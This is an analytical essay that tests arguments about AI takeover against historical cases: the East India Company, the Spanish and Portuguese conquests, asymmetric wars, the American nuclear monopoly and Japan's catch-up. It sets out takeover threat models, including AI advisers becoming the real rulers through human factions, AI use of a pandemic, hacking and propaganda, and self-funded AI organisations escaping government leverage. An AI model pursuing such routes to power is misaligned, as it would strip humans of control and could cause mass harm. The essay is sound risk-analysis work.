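A corporation that replaced its staff with AI would also lose the people who might refuse an order, leak a document or go on strike. Developers could try to train AI systems to behave ethically, but a group of well-trained systems may behave worse than one alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to AI systems that worked either singly or in teams, as a consultancy or a software developer. The teams met business goals better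 but followed their ethical rules less well. Agents that handled one small part of a task lost sight of the rules for the whole, and agents that did behave well failed to correct those that didn't. Dividing up work lets a corporation design an airliner, but it also seems to make it easier for an AI team to do something that none of its members would do alone. The study compared AI teams only with single AI agents, so it doesn't show that human firms behave better.

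Punishment through managers would become weaker because nobody can imprison an AI system, but courts could still hold the human directors responsible. Directors who can't follow what the system is doing would be in much the same position as the directors in London, who read about wars months after they began.

Rivals of equal strength would remain only if several organisations had similarly good AI systems. Arbital suggests that a developer with a two-month lead might pull far ahead if its AI could improve itself at machine speed. That depends on how fast the AI would improve, which nobody knows. Even competition between closely matched rivals might do little to help anyone else. The British and French companies in India were serious competitors, and they fought each other by arming and backing rival Indian princes.

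Dependence on things that other people control, such as electricity, chips, bank accounts and legal permission to operate, would be the longest-lasting limit on an AI-run organisation. The East India Company became less dependent after 1765, when it could buy goods with Bengal's taxes instead of silver from London. Seven years later it still needed a loan, which allowed Parliament to set terms. An AI-run organisation with its own income, data centres and guards might never need to borrow on a government's terms.

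## The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s

About 250 years before the East India Company won at Plassey, much smaller expeditions brought down the two largest empires in the Americas and seized ports around the Indian Ocean. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses these conquests to argue that an AI system wouldn't need overwhelming strength to take over the world.

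Kokotajlo was answering a view he had heard from Grace and Christiano, among others, that nobody can take over the world without first holding more power than everyone else combined. On that view, as he explained in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, an AI system that starts out in a laboratory with hardly any money would need godlike intelligence or technology to take over. He offers the conquests as counterexamples. By his account, each conqueror had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the place he was invading and had rivals on his own side. Each had only slightly better technology and slightly more cunning than his enemies. Kokotajlo concludes only that such a takeover is occasionally possible. He isn't a historian, and he first took the story from Wikipedia, so some details need correcting.

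### Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, some 15 horses and a few cannon. The governor of Cuba had tried to stop him from sailing. His target was the Aztec empire, which collected tribute from several million people. On the way inland he fought the city-state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, which then joined him. In November he entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, on an island in a lake, with a few hundred Spaniards and several thousand Tlaxcalans. The emperor, Moctezuma, received them as guests. According to Spanish accounts, Cortés took him hostage within days.

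In the spring of 1520, about 1,000 more Spaniards landed under Pánfilo de Narváez, a captain whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés. The governor himself stayed in Cuba, though Kokotajlo says he led the force. Cortés surprised Narváez at night, beat him and recruited most of his men. Meanwhile the garrison in Tenochtitlan massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died during the fighting. Cortés's army fled the city by night and lost several hundred Spaniards and probably more than a thousand Tlaxcalans.

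Cortés spent the next ten months winning over or defeating the cities around the lake. When he returned in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats built for the lake and, on Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. These numbers are rough because chroniclers tended to exaggerate the size of armies, but Spaniards probably made up about 1 percent of the attacking force. The city surrendered in August.

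Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. An epidemic had killed the previous emperor, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the throne. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro in the town of Cajamarca. He left his army camped outside and brought several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. Pizarro's men ambushed them, killed a large part of the retinue and captured Atahualpa without losing a man. Horsemen and swordsmen did most of the killing. Kokotajlo credits a volley of gunfire, but Pizarro had only about a dozen handguns and a few small cannon.

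For eight months Pizarro used his prisoner, Atahualpa, to give the empire orders and collect a ransom in gold and silver. Pizarro then executed him and marched on the capital, Cuzco, with help from the side that had lost the civil war. He installed Manco Inca as a puppet emperor. In 1536 Manco escaped, besieged Cuzco with a huge army and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the city. The last Inca stronghold, in the mountains, fell in 1572.

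The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque wanted to control the Indian Ocean's trade by holding a few strategic ports. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. In 1507 he forced Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, to pay tribute, but he had to withdraw when several of his captains deserted. In 1510 he took Goa, on India's west coast, lost it within months and took it again. In 1511 he captured Malacca, a rich city-state on the strait between India and China. Kokotajlo reports that in several of these battles the enemy had more cannon and gunpowder than the Portuguese.

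Albuquerque had not completed his plan by 1513, although Kokotajlo writes that he had. His attack on Aden failed that year when the scaling ladders broke, and he didn't secure Hormuz until 1515. Without Aden, the Portuguese couldn't close the Red Sea, and by the middle of the century merchants were again sending large amounts of pepper through it to the Mediterranean. Albuquerque won a chain of forts and a large share of the trade, but not the monopoly he wanted.

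### Weapons and ships

Guns explain little about the American conquests, although they are the popular explanation. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall points out that the Spaniards had few cannon and no roads to move them on. Damp air often spoiled the powder, and soldiers with a handgun were lucky to fire once before they had to use it as a club. The blog Far Outliers reprinted the passage as *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012).

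Restall gives much more credit to the steel sword, which was longer and less brittle than Mexican blades of volcanic glass. A Spaniard could fight for hours and kill many opponents while taking only bruises and light wounds. Metal armour seems to have mattered less. Kokotajlo notes that many Spaniards swapped theirs for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

Whether the Spanish had only a modest lead in technology depends on the standard used. Most of what Cortés brought, including steel blades and cavalry, would have been familiar to a Roman general. But people in the Americas had no iron weapons or horses, and foot soldiers in Europe and Asia had taken centuries to learn how to withstand a cavalry charge. Kokotajlo is right that the conquerors' weapons did not make them invincible, since the Aztecs killed hundreds of Spaniards in one night. But the Spanish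 also killed thousands in an ambush without losing a man, which is hard to explain if their technology was only a little better.

His description fits the Indian Ocean better, where both sides had guns and steel. The Portuguese had the advantage at sea because their ships could carry heavy cannon and withstand the recoil, while many local ships had planks sewn together with rope. They used this advantage to make money by selling passes to merchant ships and seizing ships that sailed without one. It helped them much less inland, which helps explain why Albuquerque took ports but left the inland empires alone.

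Kokotajlo also argues that equipment wasn't enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his weapons, trained them and gone home, even though they knew the country far better than the Spanish did. He is probably right, but the reason could be local politics rather than superior Spanish strategy. People in other cities would have seen warriors from one Mexican city as rivals trying to build an empire. Cortés came from outside, so enemies of the Aztecs could join him without submitting to a neighbour.

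### Experience and hostages

Kokotajlo guesses that the conquerors combined better technology with better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned by practice. Spaniards had been conquering Caribbean islands for more than twenty years before Cortés sailed, and the Canaries before that. The Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for about a century. Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Atahualpa apparently didn't imagine that 168 men would try to kidnap him in the middle of his own empire.

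But much of the knowledge came from local people. Cortés depended on Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke Maya and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. At first he spoke Spanish to Gerónimo de Aguilar, a friar who had learned Maya after surviving a shipwreck. Aguilar translated the Spanish into Maya, and Malintzin translated the Maya into Nahuatl. She and Cortés's allies could also tell him which cities resented the Aztecs, which few of his soldiers would have known how to find out.

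Other experienced commanders also failed. Hernando de Soto was one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca. In 1539 he landed in Florida with about 600 men, more than three times as many as Pizarro had in 1532, and marched through what is now the south-eastern United States. He took chiefs hostage wherever he could, as he had seen Pizarro do. But each chief ruled only a small area, so a captive got him food and porters only as far as the next chief's border. He died in 1542, and about half of his men eventually reached Mexico, having gained nothing.

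Hostage-taking therefore worked best against an empire whose people would obey a captive ruler. Even then, it gave the captors time more than control. The Aztecs chose a new emperor in 1520 and drove the Spaniards out. In Peru, Atahualpa's generals hesitated to attack during his eight months of captivity, which gave reinforcements time to reach Pizarro from Panama.

### Local allies

About 99 percent of the soldiers on the winning side at Tenochtitlan were from Mexico. According to Publishers Weekly's review of Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, he sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war among native peoples. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), which reviews an updated edition of the book and seven other recent histories, argues that scholars have long asked a misleading question about how a few Spaniards defeated massive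 empires. Restall now thinks that even "native allies" is a slanted term, because local leaders were often the ones who sought out the Spaniards.

These leaders had sensible reasons. The Aztecs had surrounded Tlaxcala and cut off its trade for decades. Five hundred foreigners with good swords looked like useful reinforcements, and nobody in Tlaxcala could have known how many more would follow. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians Dyck reviews, finds that life briefly improved for some Nahuatl-speaking peoples after the Aztecs fell. Tlaxcala kept its own government and some privileges under Spanish rule, but it had helped replace the Aztec empire with one it couldn't leave.

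Allies mattered in Peru as well. When Manco besieged Cuzco, fewer than 200 Spaniards were inside. Their Andean allies grew from under 1,000 to more than 4,000 after two of Manco's brothers changed sides. Restall thinks Manco would probably have destroyed Pizarro's forces without this help. In India, a Hindu privateer named Timoji encouraged Albuquerque to attack Goa and brought men to help him.

Kokotajlo generalizes from these facts to a model of military takeover as a diplomatic process. A newcomer persuades people to obey him, partly by winning battles and partly by being the leader others expect everyone to rally around. Each victory brings in allies for the next battle. By the final siege, Cortés's coalition was roughly as large as the army inside the city, so he never had to beat the whole Aztec empire with 500 men.

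A coalition that grows because people expect it to win can fall apart just as quickly when they stop expecting that. After the Aztecs captured dozens of Spaniards in a battle in June 1521, most of Cortés's allies went home. They came back when the Aztecs failed to defeat him.

This supports Kokotajlo's view that a group can take over without starting with more power than everyone else combined, since Cortés plainly didn't. But Kokotajlo once summed up the case as a force taking over a region 10,000 times its size, which compares Cortés's 500 men with the millions in the empire and leaves out the tens of thousands who fought beside them. The case shows that a small group can end up leading a very large one, but not that it can defeat one.

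### Disease

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI forecasting, objected that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause. Smallpox and other diseases from Europe killed people in the Americas who had no immunity, while most Spaniards had already survived them. Barnett cited estimates that smallpox killed between 60 and 90 percent of the Inca population within a few years, including much of its leadership. He added that Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late nineteenth century. If disease was the main cause, Barnett argued, the conquests are weak evidence of what a small lead in technology or cunning can achieve.

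Kokotajlo replied that disease hadn't helped Albuquerque. He also argued that losing 90 percent of a population cuts its strength by a factor of about ten, which still leaves an empire a thousand times larger than the invading force. Barnett answered that a society in which nine out of ten people have died hardly has a chain of command left, so its strength would fall by far more than its population. Kokotajlo added a caveat to his essay, limiting the lesson to times of "chaos & disruption". He later withdrew the caveat, saying he had read three giant history books and that his original claims were correct.

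The dates support part of his withdrawal. Before smallpox reached Tenochtitlan, Cortés had already won over Tlaxcala, entered the capital, beaten Narváez and been driven out by the Aztecs. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman places the outbreak in Tenochtitlan at the end of 1520, only months before the city fell. The disease killed Moctezuma's successor, leaving an inexperienced ruler to face the siege. Though he sees other problems with the disease explanation, Hoffman accepts this as evidence for it. Cortés therefore didn't need an epidemic to build a coalition in Mexico, but his attempt to hold the capital before the outbreak failed.

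In Peru the epidemic struck before Pizarro arrived, and it may have caused the war of succession that he exploited. Historians still debate whether it was smallpox. Kokotajlo argued that the worst was over by the time Pizarro arrived, and that initial losses were closer to half the population, comparable to the Black Death in Europe. He predicted that small bands of outsiders hadn't taken over European kingdoms after the Black Death. That is a reasonable argument that an epidemic alone isn't enough for such a conquest, but the Black Death killed invaders and defenders alike, whereas the American epidemics mostly spared the Europeans.

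The comparison with Africa is also inconclusive. Africans had immunity to smallpox and Europeans had none to malaria, so disease helped the defenders. According to HistoryNet, Portuguese control of Angola remained marginal into the twentieth century. This is consistent with disease having mattered a great deal, but it doesn't show what steel and horses would have achieved if disease had favoured neither side.

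Kokotajlo's reading is also a weak basis for certainty. One of the three books he read was *The Conquest of Mexico and the Conquest of Peru*, apparently William Prescott's histories from the 1840s. Historians now distrust Prescott, as the title of Dyck's essay suggests. They object that he and his followers cast brave and resourceful Europeans as the main actors and everyone else in supporting parts. Someone who learns the story from Prescott will probably conclude that the conquerors' cunning decided the outcome.

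Restall's account is more convincing because it combines several causes. In the passage on Far Outliers, he names disease, native disunity and steel, and argues that Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed if any one of them had been missing. Swords kept the Spaniards alive until allies could rescue them, and epidemics then disrupted the native defence. Disease probably mattered most after the battles, because Mexico's population fell by more than three-quarters over the following century, which made it much harder for anyone to drive the Spaniards out.

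### Did Europe have a military lead at all?

Hoffman argues that Europe had a lead in gunpowder technology. In Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, he points out that disease can't explain the colonisation of India, where people had the same immunity as Europeans. *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (Hoffman, 2012) explains the lead with a model of military competition in which rulers get better at war by fighting.

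The basic logic fits in a few lines. Suppose two rulers fight over a prize worth *P*, such as a province, and each ruler's chance of winning is his share of the total military effort. If a unit of effort costs each of them *c*, then neither can gain by changing his effort when both choose

effort = *P* / (4*c*)

Each ruler then spends *P*/4, so a prize worth 100 leads each to spend 25. Doubling the prize or halving the cost of raising troops and money doubles the effort. More effort means more practice with guns, which leads to improvements. In Hoffman's account, European rulers fought constantly for large prizes and could tax heavily, while political and military conditions elsewhere gave rulers less reason to keep improving their guns. Over the generations, this rivalry, which had little to do with anyone's intelligence, produced a gap in weapons.

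The political scientist Jason Sharman disputes the military explanation. In *Myths of military revolution*, he argues that Europe's expeditions overseas lacked the features of its supposed military revolution. Large, drilled armies of musketeers fought in Germany and Flanders, not in Mexico or Goa. He thinks that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded mainly by finding local allies and deferring to powerful states. According to Times Higher Education's review of his book *Empires of the Weak*, trading rights in Asia and Africa largely depended on the goodwill of rulers such as the Mughals. The review adds that European states fielded large professional armies against a non-European enemy only in North Africa and Eastern Europe, where they lost to the Ottomans more often than they won.

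Hoffman and Sharman disagree less about the early 1500s than their titles suggest. In his abstract, Hoffman dates European dominance in gunpowder technology to the 1700s, so Cortés conquered Mexico two centuries earlier without it. Sharman is persuasive about land warfare in Asia but goes too far if he means that ships made little difference. A thousand Portuguese could hardly have held forts from Hormuz to Malacca without controlling the sea between them. In another review of Sharman's book, Gordon reports that Sharman contrasts Asia's land empires, which lasted for centuries, with Europe's maritime ones, which lasted for decades. Goa doesn't fit this contrast, because Portugal kept it until 1961.

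### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo rejects the idea that he chose his cases for their success. He argues that three such conquerors from one corner of Europe within a few decades can't be a coincidence. He had predicted a third case from Cortés and Pizarro, and he found Albuquerque after about 20 minutes of searching. But he was looking for successful conquerors, so finding another doesn't show how often similar expeditions failed. Restall writes that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones, and several of the failures had equipment and commanders much like those of the famous victories.

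| Expedition | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narváez in Florida, 1528 | About 300 men marched inland | Four survivors reached Mexico eight years later |
| De Soto in south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | About 600 men and over 200 horses | De Soto and about half his men died, and no colony followed |
| Montejo in Yucatán, 1527–35 | About 400 men at the start | The Maya drove the Spaniards out |
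| Portuguese ships off southern China, 1521–22 | A few armed ships | The Chinese navy defeated them twice |
| King Sebastian of Portugal in Morocco, 1578 | At least 16,000 men | Sebastian died, and the Moroccans killed or captured nearly his whole army |

Asked about failed expeditions, Kokotajlo said that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He also argues that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so the Spaniards had no others to fail against. This is a fair defence, but it limits the lesson to centralised empires with many resentful subjects. Small forces brought down two of these, and did much worse where power was scattered.

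Yucatán is the best comparison because the Maya there shared much of their culture with the Aztecs and had similar weapons. Francisco de Montejo had sailed with Cortés and also looked for local allies. But the Maya lived in more than a dozen separate states, so a treaty with one noble family won the support of only a small part of the peninsula. Montejo's son founded a lasting capital in 1542. The last independent Maya kingdom, in the forests to the south, did not fall until 1697.

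Support from a local faction isn't always enough. Sebastian of Portugal invaded Morocco with an army many times larger than Cortés's original force, and fought alongside a deposed sultan who wanted his throne back. He lost to the reigning sultan, who had more men, good cavalry and plenty of guns. The Spaniards did little better along the North African coast. According to *Spain and the Military Revolution*, they built fortresses there but never really broke out of them, and they relied almost entirely on supplies from Spain.

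Even the successful conquests took longer than they appear to have. Restall calls the completeness of the conquest a myth, since it was still going on at the end of the sixteenth century, and for years Spaniards ruled through local nobles who kept collecting the old tribute. Kokotajlo reasonably replies that the date that matters for the conquered is when they can no longer throw the invaders out, even if full control takes another century. By that measure Mexico probably had until 1521. Peru had until at least 1536, when Manco came close to winning, so its people had several years to learn how Spaniards fought. Manco's followers captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder, but they still failed to drive the Spaniards out.

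### From conquerors to AI systems

All of these outcomes can be explained without a difference in intelligence. There is no good evidence that Spaniards reasoned better than Aztecs or Incas, and many of the conquerors had little education. In a review of Restall's book, the Native American news outlet ICT describes them as freebooting tradesmen who often barely knew how to read, and Pizarro couldn't read at all. The gaps were in weapons, experience and immunity. The conquests therefore show that a capability gap can lead to domination, but they provide almost no evidence about what a gap in reasoning alone would do.

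Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system's intelligence might give it the same benefits that experience gave the conquerors. He adds that if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, because they won without one. This holds only if an AI system would have whatever advantages they did have. If they won because steel protected them and smallpox didn't kill them, their success is no reason to expect the same results from a system without comparable advantages, however cunning it is.

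Some of the conquistadors' advantages might have equivalents for AI. Kokotajlo mentions better software for piloting drones, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence and spreading propaganda, none of which requires new physics. Barnett thought the more natural lesson was that an AI system might use a pandemic, which would harm people but not machines. An AI system that has read thousands of histories of conquest would also start with some second-hand experience. Atahualpa had never heard of Cortés, but the people facing an AI system could read the same histories.

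The conquistadors' use of local factions is the part of the story that best carries over to AI. Kokotajlo suggests imagining humans fighting other humans who have AI advisers, rather than humans fighting robots. In this scenario, the side with the advisers wins, and the advisers end up as the real rulers, with loyal humans putting down the rest. Governments and companies already have rivals they would like to beat, as Tlaxcala did, and an AI system that seems too weak to be a threat may look like a very good ally. Kokotajlo also thinks several AI systems could take over while competing with one another, since Pizarro's men won Peru and then fought a civil war over it.

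The conquests also differ from the case of AI. The Tlaxcalans had no way to inspect the Spaniards or switch them off, while people build AI systems and can study them before relying on them. Modern rivals could also agree not to give an AI adviser control of their weapons, though the peoples around Tenochtitlan never reached a comparable agreement about Cortés. The world has nearly 200 states and no single ruler to capture, so it is more like Yucatán than Peru, except where many states depend on the same few companies or networks.

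The conquerors' motives are the least useful part of this history as a guide to AI. Spaniards came to live off other people's work. The Crown granted them the labour and tribute of whole towns, and officials later drafted Andean villagers to mine silver at Potosí in terrible conditions. The Spaniards needed these people alive, so the epidemics that had helped them win also deprived them of workers. An AI system that took power before machines could run power stations and make chips would also need human workers. Once machines could do that work, it would have no reason to enslave people, but it would also lose a selfish reason to keep them alive. Where European settlers wanted land more than labour, as in much of English North America, they mostly pushed the inhabitants out.

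## Stronger states that lost, held back or were caught up with

In Mexico and Peru, a small force of outsiders came to rule a huge population. States with far more people and soldiers than their opponents have often done worse. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, measured how often this happened in wars between 1800 and 1998. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's total because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. He kept only the wars in which the stronger side's total was still at least five times the weaker side's. His measure ignores technology and skill.

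In a 2005 book with the same title, Arreguín-Toft extended the count to 200 wars and found that the stronger side won 71.5 percent of them. Its advantage shrank over time, and in the second half of the twentieth century it lost slightly more often than it won. He counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, so the weaker side only survived some of the wars it is counted as winning.

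Arreguín-Toft argues that the result depends on whether the two sides take the same approach. A direct approach aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by beating its army, while an indirect approach aims to break the enemy's will. The indirect approach is guerrilla war for the weaker side and, for the stronger side, what he calls barbarism, such as killing civilians or bombing cities. When both sides took the same approach, the stronger side won 76 percent of the time. When their approaches differed, the weaker side won 63 percent of the time, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average instead of 2.7. Long wars hurt the stronger side because its leaders have usually promised a quick victory.

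| Period | Weaker side's share of wins | Share of wars with opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–99 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–49 | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950–99 | 51.2% | 22.2% |

Strategy explains individual wars better than it explains the trend. If the weaker side's odds had stayed the same for each pairing of strategies, the more frequent use of opposite approaches by the two sides would have raised its share of wins only from about 26 to about 33 percent. That share actually rose from 12 to 51 percent, so something else must have changed too.

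The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that the weaker side wins because it has more at stake. It is fighting to survive, while the stronger side would survive defeat, so its public eventually tires of the war. Arreguín-Toft replies that strong states often convince themselves that everything is at stake. Britain fought two small Boer republics in southern Africa because it thought its hold on India depended on the sea route around the Cape. He also argues that Mack's theory can't explain a trend among wars with similar gaps in size. But more people gained the vote over those two centuries, and news from the front reached them faster, so public weariness may have come to matter more.

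Changes in weapons are another possible explanation. Pischedda, Gilli and Gilli (2025) find in *Weapons of the Weak* that guerrillas did better as rifles and other small arms became deadlier. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson blame the stronger side's own technology. Soldiers who travel in vehicles spend less time among local people, so they learn less about who is a guerrilla. Lyall and Wilson also found that states lost more often when they were foreign occupiers or when the insurgents had outside support. But even without outside support, weaker sides in Arreguín-Toft's data were three times as likely to win when the two sides' approaches differed.

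In *War Aims and War Outcomes*, Sullivan (2007) looks instead at what the stronger side wanted. She studied 122 conflicts since 1945 in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. According to the University of Georgia, where she taught, the stronger powers failed in 39 percent of these conflicts. They succeeded 75 percent of the time when they could reach their goal by force alone, but less than half the time when they needed the opponent to cooperate. Interventions lasted 15 months on average when force alone was enough and 36 months when cooperation was needed, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan*.

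The University of Georgia's *power play* describes a model that gives the Soviet Union a 7 percent chance of success in Afghanistan and the United States a 93 percent chance in the 1991 Gulf War. The model predicted the outcomes of about 80 percent of the conflicts correctly, while always betting on the stronger side would have been right 61 percent of the time.

### Vietnam

In 1965 the United States had ten times as many people and soldiers as North Vietnam. By Arreguín-Toft's measure, it and its allies were about 53 times as strong. They wanted a stable, non-communist South Vietnam.

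American aircraft bombed North Vietnam from March 1965 to November 1968 to make it stop supporting the guerrillas in the South. But the North had little industry to destroy, and its weapons came from the Soviet Union and China. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, eventually concluded that strategic bombing could not work against it.

On the ground, the Americans won nearly all the large battles. North Vietnam's commanders studied their defeats and taught their soldiers to fight so close to American units that the Americans could not safely use artillery or air strikes. They also put more effort into guerrilla war. American generals hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the North could replace them, but about 200,000 North Vietnamese men reached military age every year. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, former Pentagon analysts, argued in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that the communists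 started most of the fighting and so could limit their losses by fighting less.

The Americans had the most trouble in the villages. Jeffrey Race, a former US Army adviser, studied one province near Saigon in *War Comes to Long An* (1972) and concluded that the communists had largely won there before American combat troops arrived in 1965. The communists had given land to poor farmers and promoted local people, while the government's officials often came from elsewhere and sided with landlords. Killing guerrillas could not give villagers a reason to obey Saigon, and the Americans' heavy use of artillery and air strikes also killed many of the civilians whose support they needed.

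Guerrilla war helped wear down American support for the war, and the last American combat troops left Vietnam in 1973. Two years later, the South Vietnamese army collapsed without American air power, and a regular North Vietnamese army with tanks, rather than guerrillas, captured Saigon.

The United States failed in Vietnam partly because its leaders held back much of its military power. President Lyndon Johnson did not invade the North, partly because he feared that China would send in its army, as it had in Korea. McNamara concluded in 1967 that the North might have a breaking point, but that reaching it would have meant something close to genocide.

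McNamara had filled the Pentagon with unusually able analysts, so the war effort did not lack intelligence either. The political writer Hanania argues in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* that some problems, such as bringing democracy to China, are so hard that extra intelligence barely helps. Building a popular government in South Vietnam may have been another. But a cleverer planner might have advised against the war. McNamara himself came to doubt it, and Johnson did not take his advice.

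How often stronger states win depends heavily on what they are trying to do, as the American war in Afghanistan shows. Arreguín-Toft (2005) treats that war as a victory within months. A later review in Small Wars Journal noted that the United States was still fighting after a decade, and in August 2021 the Taliban retook Kabul. The Americans had overthrown a government in about two months, then failed for twenty years to establish one that could survive without them. World Politics Review's *Under the Influence* reports a similar pattern in the 126 wars that Sullivan and Michael Koch studied. Great powers nearly always succeeded when they wanted to topple a government or defend an ally, but less than a third of the time when they wanted to dictate another country's politics.

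### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had already used two. Yet it did not conquer the Soviet Union or stop the Soviets from building their own.

The American lead in atomic weapons was smaller than it looked. According to declassified figures that the historian David Rosenberg published in 1982, the United States had 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The military stored the bombs in parts, and a team of 39 needed about two days to assemble one. In 1948 only about 30 aircraft could drop them. In 1949 a military committee estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from overrunning western Europe.

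Some influential people still wanted to exploit the monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that America, if it were ruthlessly realistic, would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. John von Neumann, who had helped design the bomb, favoured attacking the Soviets. The historian Marc Trachtenberg shows in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that such ideas had support well beyond a fringe. But von Neumann's brilliance did not give him the authority to start a war, and President Harry Truman did not want one.

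Truman had practical reasons for restraint. The American armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million two years later, while the Soviet army stood in the middle of Europe. He also seemed to have time, since in July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. He had moral reasons too. According to the diary of David Lilienthal, who ran the atomic energy programme, Truman told his advisers in 1948 that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. NSC-68, a government policy paper of 1950, rejected a surprise attack because it would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender and because many Americans would find it repugnant.

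The bomb was also of limited use as a threat. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when it had no bomb, and the United States responded by flying in food and coal. In 1946, the United States had offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy, but the Soviet government refused to accept controls while the United States still had them.

The American nuclear monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had given the Soviets the design. David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying saved the Soviet programme only one or two years. Soviet physicists could have worked out a design themselves, and they knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible.

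This case is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that a party with a decisive lead will choose not to use it, because American planners doubted that their lead was decisive. Nobody knows what they would have done if they had had a thousand bombs and faced no Soviet army in Europe.

### China and Japan face Western warships

In China, a gap in weapons did decide the outcome. The Chinese government wanted to stop British merchants from selling opium, and in 1839 its commissioner in Canton, Lin Zexu, destroyed more than 1,000 tons of it. Britain sent a fleet. China had about 400 million people and, on paper, 800,000 soldiers, so Arreguín-Toft's measure would make it far stronger than Britain, not counting Britain's empire. But British steamships could tow heavily armed sailing ships up China's rivers. In 1842 the British captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the Yangtze, and cut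 the route that carried grain to Beijing. The emperor then agreed to hand over Hong Kong, open five ports and pay 21 million silver dollars.

In 1860, near the end of the Second Opium War, fewer than 20,000 British and French soldiers captured Beijing and burned the emperor's Summer Palace. They then went home, and the Qing dynasty lasted until 1912. Britain mainly wanted trade, and dealing with a weak government that kept its treaties was cheaper than governing 400 million people.

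Japan's rulers had heard about China's defeat by the time Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships in July 1853. He came back the next year with a larger fleet, and Japan agreed to open two ports. Under further treaties in 1858, Japan lost control of its tariffs and the right to try most foreigners in its own courts.

The Japanese had already begun to copy Western weapons. In 1850 engineers in the domain of Saga followed a Dutch book to build a furnace for casting iron cannon. From 1855 Dutch officers taught at a naval school in Nagasaki, and Japan bought steamships from the Netherlands. In 1863 the Chōshū domain secretly sent five young men to Britain, where they studied at University College London. One of them, Itō Hirobumi, became Japan's first prime minister.

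After a change of regime in 1868, Japan's new government introduced conscription and compulsory schooling, abolished the samurai's privileges, hired thousands of foreign engineers and teachers, and translated a great many technical books. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Réka Juhász, Shogo Sakabe and David Weinstein, 2024) found that Japan began to specialise in industries that could benefit from Western patents only after it had about as much technical knowledge in print as Germany had in 1870.

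Japan defeated China in 1895, 42 years after Perry's arrival, and destroyed a Russian fleet ten years later. British shipyards had built all four of Japan's battleships in that battle, and Japan kept ordering large warships from Britain until 1910. Japan therefore took about half a century to catch up in fighting and nearly sixty years in shipbuilding. It also used warships to force a treaty on Korea in 1876, as Perry had done to Japan, and annexed Korea in 1910.

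China tried to catch up as well. It built arsenals and shipyards in the 1860s and later bought two German battleships. Both were larger than any ship Japan had when the two countries went to war in 1894, but China still lost. It had not built a state that could use the ships well. A civil war had killed at least 20 million people between 1850 and 1864, and the navy consisted of separate regional fleets, most of which stayed out of the fighting.

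A simple model shows when catching up works. The economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed it in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). Suppose the leader improves at a rate *g* each year, and the follower closes a fraction *c* of the gap each year by copying. The follower's level eventually settles at this share of the leader's:

*c* / (*c* + *g*)

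A follower that closes 10 percent of the gap each year levels off at about 83 percent of the leader's level if the leader improves by 2 percent a year, but at only about 17 percent if the leader improves by 50 percent a year. In this model, copying alone never closes the gap completely, and Japan also needed engineers who could improve on what they copied. It lacked knowledge and machines, but it could train such engineers because its students were as capable of learning engineering as British ones.

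### Would the same limits hold against AI?

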